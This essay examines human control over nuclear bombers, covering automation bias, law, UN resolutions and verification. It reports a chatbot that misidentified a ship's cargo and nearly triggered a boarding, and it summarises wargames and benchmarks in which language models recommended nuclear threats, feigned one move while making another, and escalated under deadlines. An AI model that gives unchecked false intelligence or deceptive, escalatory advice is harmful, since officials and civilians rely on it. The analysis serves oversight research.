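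Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces much of CNN's account. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst at a special operations command had used a chatbot, which had wrongly identified the cargo. One anonymous source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war", but nobody can say how China would have responded to a boarding.

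According to *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter summary of the CNN story, the analyst used a chatbot to draw a conclusion from public shipping data and secret intercepts, then had AI format the result as a standard intelligence report. If this is accurate, the second step may have done more harm than the first, because officers who receive a report in the usual format assume that someone has already checked it, as people at Minot assumed about the missiles.

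IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators then asked that inspectors general be given unrestricted access to investigate this and another incident. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, citing CNN, adds that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards.

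The analyst believed the chatbot, and others passed the report on. Officials stopped the operation because they checked the evidence behind the report. The boarding party could not have done this, because its members had a genuine order and no way of knowing that the cargo was harmless. A bomber crew would be in the same position.

Other research suggests that the analyst's mistake was common. In a January study described by Defense One (2026), researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results. Some relied on an answer even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender".

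### Accurate information and bad decisions

Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Lin warn in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in 2026, that AI can lead to nuclear war while people remain formally in charge. It can give leaders more information than they can absorb, and faster than they can think about it. Better AI would reduce the number of false reports, but Slovic and Lin argue that this would not be enough. Even a correct report that an enemy's mobile missile launchers are moving could alarm an official who is already worried and lacks the context to interpret it.

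Their main concern is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep up with the number of victims. They cite a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, published in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Participants imagined a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. They could continue the war or end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city, which would prevent further American troop deaths.

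| Choice offered | Support for a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| Continue the war, or kill 100,000 civilians | 31.6% |
| Continue the war, or kill 2 million civilians | 27.6% |
| All three together | 40% in total, including 5.1% for killing 2 million |

When people were offered only one nuclear option, they reacted almost identically whether it would kill 100,000 people or 2 million. Seeing both options made the larger death toll meaningful, and support for that strike fell sharply. But it also made the smaller strike look moderate, and more people chose some kind of nuclear attack than when only one was offered.

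A president also chooses from options that other people have prepared. If advisers, or an AI system that helps them, include a very destructive option, the others may look restrained by comparison. The mix of options could influence the choice even if the president is in the loop and has accurate casualty figures. People answering a survey have less at stake than a president and no advisers to argue with, so the size of the effect in a real crisis is unknown.

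This weakens the idea that a decision is safe because a human makes it, but it is not an argument for letting a machine decide. A bomber's hours in the air would help if advisers used them to explain what a strike would do and to raise again the option of not attacking.

### Language models in simulated crises

If advisers will use language models, the models' advice matters. The strongest 2026 evidence on that advice is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation between states. The researchers varied which country was deciding and asked eight models to recommend a course of action. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random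 order, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%.

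The models' inconsistency may matter more to an adviser than their aggressiveness. Five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time. An official who asked once would get a fluent recommendation, with no sign that the same model might give a different one a minute later. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, though five matching answers from one model are not five independent opinions. Most of the models chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea than when advising any other country. Three chose them more often when the prompt stressed a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike.

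Jensen and colleagues deliberately wrote scenarios with no correct answers, so the results cannot show that a given model advises badly. A human strategist might sometimes recommend a nuclear threat. The multiple-choice format also excludes most of what diplomats do, and the researchers did not intend it to resemble how officials use these systems.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a richer setting but much less data. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, choosing moves that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time and could announce one move while making another. No model ever gave way or withdrew, although some reduced the violence under pressure. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

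Deadlines changed the models' behavior sharply. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. With so few games, this result is only suggestive, but it fits the evidence that people are more likely to make bad choices when they have less time.

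The games had features that could have encouraged escalation. Every game ended with a winner, which few real crises do. Payne also added random accidents that replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, takes its title from the finding that these accidents led to full-scale nuclear war more often than the models' own decisions did. Such wars were rare in the games, so the ratio is based on very few cases. Neither study tested a person working with a model, which is the situation that would arise in practice.

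### Who should bear the responsibility

Some people would want a crew aboard even if it never caught a mistake. They argue that killing on this scale should require people to do it in person, risk their own lives and answer for it afterward. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If a machine chose its own targets and committed what would otherwise be a war crime, it might be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, who had not made the choice, and pointless to blame the machine.

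Sparrow's argument applies to a bomber that decides for itself. Remote operators who authenticate an order and send the release command have made a choice. A court could hold them responsible for it as easily as it could a pilot, and perhaps more easily, because the ground station would record their actions and they would be alive to answer questions. Remote operators can also be troubled by what they do. In a 2014 study of more than 1,000 U.S. Air Force drone operators, about 4% reported serious symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Combat is not the only possible cause, but the figure casts doubt on the idea that killing from a distance feels like a game.

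A B-52 crew, too, is distant from its victims, releasing its nuclear missiles from so far away that it will never see the target city. If killing is morally serious because the killer is close to the victims, the crew has already lost most of that closeness.

In 1981 Roger Fisher, a law professor at Harvard, applied this reasoning to the president. He proposed placing the nuclear codes in a capsule beside a volunteer's heart, so that the president would have to kill the volunteer with a knife before ordering an attack. Friends at the Pentagon told Fisher that this was terrible because it might distort the president's judgment, and he might never give the order. Fisher meant the proposal as a provocation, but it directly addresses psychic numbing. It also places the moral burden on the president, who is equally far from the killing whether or not the bomber has a crew.

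Crews face danger that remote operators do not, and this may affect how much other people trust them. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed American troops who direct air strikes from the ground and reported in 2017 that many preferred crewed aircraft to drones, especially when soldiers nearby were in danger. Some thought a pilot overhead would understand their situation better. People with experience of drone operations disputed the finding, partly because many of the troops surveyed had worked little with armed drones. They also pointed to ground units that valued drones' ability to stay overhead for hours.

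Even if the preference is widespread, it reflects trust rather than performance. It also concerns strikes close to friendly soldiers, where a misunderstanding could kill them within seconds, whereas a nuclear bomber has no one on the ground directing it. The survey is better evidence of how officers might react to an unmanned nuclear bomber than of whether it would be safe.

In another experiment by Skitka's team, students who knew they would have to justify their performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. The airline pilots who felt personally accountable were also more likely to check the automation against other instruments. A named officer who expects to explain a decision may therefore be a better safeguard than an anonymous one, whether in a cockpit or on the ground.

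That benefit disappears when responsibility is spread across many people and machines. After an American missile killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school in 2026, many critics blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. The senators who asked about the Chinese ship also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in a strike at Minab, apparently the same strike. Both explanations could be true, because people have to keep the data current. An unmanned nuclear bomber would create the same problem if its operators could blame the software and its programmers could blame the operators.

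### When a person is more than a formality

The evidence best supports putting people where they can question a warning before anyone takes an irreversible step. The officers who rejected the alarms of 1979 and 1980 questioned warnings in this way, as did Petrov and the officials who rechecked the report on the Chinese ship. There is much less evidence that the person who carries out an order will judge whether it is right. At that stage, a crew's more credible contribution is physical control of the weapons.

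| Case | Time to decide | Evidence besides the computer's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | Images, radar and his knowledge of the system | He reported the warning as false |
| Students in the 1999 experiment | Enough to look at the gauges | Gauges they knew to be accurate | They followed false advice about 65% of the time |
| Patriot crew and the Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Very little | They shot down a friendly aircraft |
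| Chinese ship, 2026 | Not public | The material behind the report | Officials stopped the boarding at the last moment |

Time helps only if people can use it to check the machine against a source that does not share its fault. A second summary by the same chatbot would not have identified the cargo correctly, and a second officer reading the same false display adds little. Even with time and reliable gauges, the students still followed the computer in most of their decisions.

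Training can increase or reduce overreliance on automation. The Patriot crews learned to react fast and trust the software, while the students who learned about automation bias became better at rejecting false advice. Pogrebna and Paul's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making* describes a European workshop that used a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis, with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs, to study how human and machine biases interact. Exercises like this could include wrong advice so that officers get used to finding errors.

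The person must also be able to stop the next step, know how, and not expect punishment for a reasonable refusal. The officer who readied the Patriot launchers had the authority to stop them but did not know what his order would do. Hering lost his career for asking about a check on launch orders. A government that wants people to question warnings that may be false has to protect them even when the warning turns out to be true.

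A military could partly measure how reliably officers catch false warnings by inserting some into exercises without telling the officers and counting how many they catch. To be 95% confident that officers miss fewer than 1 in 100, it would need about 300 such tests with no misses. It would also have to include realistic true warnings, or officers could score perfectly by rejecting everything. Even then, the tests could not reproduce the fear of a real attack.

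Most of these conditions are easier to meet on the ground. Officers at a command center or ground station can telephone a radar site, consult a specialist or ask an ally what it sees, while a crew far from home has a few coded messages and whatever it knew at take-off. The evidence on human judgment therefore supports careful checking before an order is sent more than it supports relying on a pilot to reconsider it.

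## What laws and international commitments require

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but their promises differ. Three bomber designs illustrate the differences. On a crewed bomber, pilots release the weapons. A remotely flown bomber can release a weapon only after two operators on the ground send a command. A preset bomber attacks by itself when it detects conditions its government chose beforehand, such as a lost communications link together with signs of nuclear explosions.

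### American policy and law

In October 2022, the Biden administration promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warnings and advice, and "executing" covers everything between the order and the release of the weapon. Two years later, a White House framework for AI in national security barred agencies from using AI to remove that human.

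Neither document is a law, and the administration that wrote them left office in January 2025. A president can abandon such policies without asking Congress, so the pledge stands only as long as the current administration chooses to follow it.

Congress wrote part of the principle into law in December 2024, in Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. The section makes it U.S. policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three concerns: how weapon systems function, how forces validate messages from their commanders, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons.

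According to AGORA's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the section's title begins "Sense of Congress", the usual label for a statement of opinion. The section goes further by declaring a national policy, but it still uses "should", sets no penalty and withholds no money. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and several House members introduced a stricter bill that would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

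In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop Section 1638, notes that the policy leaves room for AI in early warning and strategic communications, and states that it keeps final authorization firmly under human control. The section is meant to preserve that control, but a declaration of policy cannot guarantee it.

Section 1638 also applies only to AI. A preset bomber could rely on a timer and a radiation sensor, which few people would call AI, and the Soviet Perimeter system did not need machine learning. A government lawyer could argue that the section does not cover such a bomber, although it would remove the human action that Congress wanted to protect.

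The defense act for the following year contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The most notable set up a steering committee on advanced AI and required a common way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models. Neither changes Section 1638. Drafts of the fiscal 2027 act also deal with autonomous weapons policy.

None of these texts mentions having a crew aboard the aircraft. Congress even encouraged unmanned strike aircraft in the defense act for fiscal 2001, which set a goal that a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft be unmanned by 2010, but the services fell far short.

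### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Military staff must follow the directive, but the department can rewrite it. It requires that weapon systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons, but senior officials must review most of them before development and again before the military fields them.

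A remotely flown bomber would pass easily, because operators choose the target and send the release command. A preset bomber is a harder case, because if officers have already chosen its targets, the software decides only when to attack, and the aircraft might not count as an autonomous weapon. The 2012 version also barred unmanned aircraft that lost communications from attacking any target that an authorized operator had not already selected. A preset bomber with an approved target list would meet that requirement too.

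The directive mainly protects against machines that choose the wrong target. A preset nuclear bomber could hit the target its government had chosen, but at a time when nobody wanted a nuclear war. Officials could still reject such a bomber for allowing too little human judgment, but the directive lets them decide how much is appropriate.

### Britain, France and China

Britain, France and the United States promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They described this as long-standing policy. The commitment is political and has no enforcement procedure.

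The commitment to human control currently matters more for French aircraft than for British ones. France's crewed Rafale fighters carry nuclear missiles, while all of Britain's own nuclear weapons are on submarines. In 2025, Britain announced that it would buy F-35A fighters and join NATO's nuclear mission, in which the aircraft would carry American bombs.

The United States also proposed a similar sentence to other countries in a February 2023 declaration on military AI, but removed the sentence before publishing the final version that November.

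The Chinese commitment is narrower. President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is not a treaty, sets out no procedure and does not define control. It concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Section 1638 also protects human action in carrying out that decision. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats the two as the same policy despite this difference.

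The difference between the Lima wording and the American, British and French wording could be decisive for a preset bomber. A leader who, in peacetime, approved the conditions for an attack could say that a human had made the decision and the aircraft was only carrying it out. A critic could reply that nobody decided to attack on the day, knowing what had happened. The Lima wording does not settle which view is right. The American, British and French wording is harder to evade because it also covers the execution of the decision.

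Russia, where a senior officer has spoken of a "pilotless" nuclear bomber, is not a party to any of these commitments.

### Votes at the United Nations

Mexico proposed the first UN resolution on AI in nuclear command in 2025. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" for nuclear weapons until those weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

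General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so the verb "demands" does not make this one binding. Mexico's delegate had assured other countries that the draft created no new mechanism or process and would cost nothing, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly. In the earlier committee vote of 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, according to Bjertén and Varella (2025) in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. China was not among them, but RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

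France and Britain therefore voted against a text that quotes their own pledge. The United States also opposed it, although American law declares a similar principle. The United States explained its position most clearly on a companion resolution about military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of "creating a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The delegation may well have had the same objection to the nuclear resolution.

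That cannot explain the French and British votes, because neither country voted against or abstained on the companion resolution, which the Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. They must have objected to something in the nuclear resolution. It applies to whole command and communications systems, asks governments to report on how they keep control, and presents these measures as a stopgap until nuclear disarmament. Governments that intend to keep their nuclear weapons could dislike each of those points and still want a human to make the decision.

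The votes are therefore poor evidence that these governments want machines to launch nuclear weapons. They do show that the governments prefer promises they can word and interpret themselves. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

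Discussions continued in 2026:

- In June, governments and nongovernmental organizations met in Geneva for the first UN gathering on AI in the military domain, as Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes.
- In November, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, was still promoting the principle that humans must always decide on the use of weapons of mass destruction, according to Luna (2026), in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*.
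- Later that month, separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from countries including the United States and Russia left open whether the rules would be legally binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.
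- On 4 December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those countries boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

The prohibition treaty would forbid all three bombers, because its parties may not have nuclear weapons of any kind. But it legally binds only the countries that have joined, and none of them has a nuclear bomber.

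### Testing the three bombers

The table shows how each text, read in its ordinary meaning, applies to the three designs. For the remotely flown bomber, it assumes a working link and operators who authenticate every order.

| Text | Legal force | Crewed bomber | Remotely flown bomber | Preset bomber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy that a president can drop | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, because nobody acts to release the weapon |
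| Section 1638, 2024 | Statute declaring a policy, with no penalty | Allowed | Allowed | Contrary to the policy if it uses AI, unclear if it does not |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Binding inside the Pentagon, which can change it | Allowed | Allowed | Not clearly forbidden if people chose the targets |
| British and French pledge, 2022 | Political commitment | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Political statement | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed, because a leader chose the conditions |
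| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Recommendation | Allowed | Allowed | Contrary to the resolution |

The texts require a person to make the decision or to take some action. A person on the ground can do either, so none of the texts requires a crew aboard. Someone who wants to keep crews in nuclear bombers therefore cannot argue that removing them would break an existing pledge.

The best argument that these texts require a crew would start with the risk of losing the link to a remotely flown bomber. The 2022 review includes a promise to keep a human in the loop for stopping nuclear use as well as for starting it. If the link failed after the operators had sent the release command but before the aircraft acted on it, nobody could stop the attack. A crew on board could still refuse to drop the bomb, although it might not know that the president had changed his mind.

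But this reading would also rule out Minuteman missiles, which nobody can stop after launch, and the Biden administration kept 400 of them under the same review. The administration evidently took "termination" to mean ending a nuclear war, which doesn't require every weapon to stay recallable until it hits.

The reading suggests that a remotely flown bomber must not attack if it loses its link before receiving a release command, because attacking would make it a preset bomber. Whether the aircraft complies with the American and European pledges could therefore depend on a few lines of code that govern what it does after losing the link.

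Having a crew aboard does not guarantee that the government keeps its promise to have a human in the loop for actions that inform the president's decision. If the president ordered an attack because of an AI warning that nobody had checked, the government would have broken that promise even if pilots carried out the attack by hand.

The closest current rule to a crew requirement is the Air Force's taxiing rule for the B-2 and B-52, which would not apply to a new type of aircraft.

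### A treaty that might have banned some unmanned bombers

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 used the absence of a pilot to help define which weapons it covered. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight.

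An armed drone that takes off from a runway fits those words fairly well, and Russia later accused the United States of violating the treaty with its armed drones. The United States answered that a drone is a launch platform, because it is an aircraft that returns to base, whereas a missile is a delivery vehicle that makes a one-way trip. The two governments never agreed on how this distinction applied.

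Under Russia's interpretation, the treaty would have banned the nuclear drone that Adam Lowther proposed in 2009, because the aircraft he wanted to base it on had a range of about 3,900 km. It would not have banned an intercontinental unmanned bomber, whose range would have been too long for the treaty to cover. The treaty ended in 2019, so it no longer restricts either aircraft.

A government that wanted to require crews would have to do so explicitly. It could promise, for example, that no aircraft designed to return to base will take off with nuclear weapons unless a qualified pilot is aboard. That wording would allow single-seat fighters and cruise missiles, which do not return. It would rule out bombers that are flown remotely or follow preset instructions, without requiring a definition of meaningful control.

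### What inspectors could and could not see

A common objection to pledges of human control is that other governments cannot check them. This is a strong objection to promises about software, but it applies less to promises about crews because people and cockpits are visible.

The United States and Russia have inspected each other's bombers under New START, which allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, some of them at bomber bases. The inspections stopped in early 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when the treaty expired. A new agreement could use similar visits to inspect cockpits, but the findings would be less conclusive than they might seem.

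| What inspectors or satellites could check | What it would establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft has no cockpit | It flies without a crew | Whether operators or software release its weapons |
| The aircraft has seats and working controls | It can fly with a crew | Whether it can also fly without one |
| Pilots board before a particular flight | That flight had a crew | What happens on other flights or in a war |
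| No unmanned flights take place | The owner is not openly practicing them | Whether software flies the aircraft while pilots watch |
| The code contains no automatic attack | The version shown is acceptable | Which version the aircraft will carry next week |

An optionally manned bomber is the hardest to check. Its cockpit looks the same whether or not the aircraft needs a pilot. The owner could also test unmanned operation with a crew aboard as a precaution, and the test would look like an ordinary training flight to an outside observer.

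Cockpit inspections can detect only visible changes. Suppose, for example, that a country has 100 nuclear bombers and has secretly removed the crew controls from five of them. Inspectors who looked into ten cockpits at random would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five. Three such visits, each with a new random sample, would raise the chance to about 80%. If the country had changed only the software in those five aircraft, the chance would be zero, however many cockpits the inspectors looked into.

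Inspectors could in principle check software with a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole program. Changing even one character would almost certainly produce a different number. But the owner would have to let foreigners connect trusted equipment to a nuclear bomber, and the inspectors would have to be sure they had measured the program the aircraft used. A match would verify the software only on that aircraft and that day. Few governments would accept this intrusion, partly because it might reveal weaknesses to an enemy.

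Even physical changes can leave doubts. When the United States converted some of its B-52s to conventional weapons under New START, Russia complained that it could not confirm that the bombers could no longer carry nuclear ones, although inspectors could look at the altered equipment.

A promise to keep crews aboard bombers is easier to check than a promise to keep humans in control, but it less directly addresses the fear that software will decide when to attack. Under the first promise, inspectors would approve a bomber with two pilots aboard even if software chose when to attack. They would object to a remotely flown bomber even if humans strictly controlled every weapon release.

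Pledges that foreigners cannot verify may still have some effect at home. Members of Congress and auditors with security clearances can ask to see requirements, budgets and test results that Russian inspectors will never see. An engineer who is told to add an automatic attack mode can point to a published policy against it. These checks are much weaker in countries where officials cannot question the leadership, and a rival government cannot know how well they work.

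### Turning the principle into practice

Several proposals from 2026 are based on the view that a promise of human control is too vague. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that it is unclear what counts as meaningful control when leaders depend on AI assessments, or when AI has shortened decision time so much that people need it to keep up. AI can influence a nuclear decision through intelligence, targeting and cyber operations without having a role in the launch system.

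Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to hold fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent examinations of nuclear weapons and related systems. Governments repeat them periodically to reduce the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, led such a review for the Pentagon in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Williams wants reviews to take account of AI because older ones could assume that systems behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

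Reviewers of an unmanned bomber could examine what the pledges leave out. They could cut its communications link during unarmed test flights and see whether it returns to base. They could ask who can change its software, how many people must approve a change, and whether a navigation update could affect the weapon controls. They could also check that operators have enough time and information to reject a doubtful order.

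A review of this kind avoids much of the verification problem because a government examining its own weapons has nothing to hide from its own cleared experts. It does much less to reassure foreigners, who would learn that a review had taken place and perhaps read a short summary, but could not tell whether the reviewers were independent or whether the government had fixed the problems they found. Software also changes more often than governments commission reviews, so a new version might need another review before it flew with nuclear weapons.

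Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that works to reduce the dangers of nuclear weapons. In his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he accepts that AI can process more information faster, but warns that the resulting pace could weaken human oversight of both decisions and the plans behind them. He quotes the head of U.S. Strategic Command, who said that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyze and interpret large amounts of data.

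His concern applies equally to all three bombers, because a president chooses from prepared plans no matter who or what flies the aircraft. A pledge that covers only the final order would not keep the preparation of those plans under human control.

*AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, 2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. For bombers, the easiest agreement to reach would probably be to keep a pilot aboard any aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. No country is known to fly such aircraft without one, so no government would have to give up an existing weapon. An agreement that an aircraft will never attack when its communications link is silent would address a greater danger, but each government would have to trust the other to comply.
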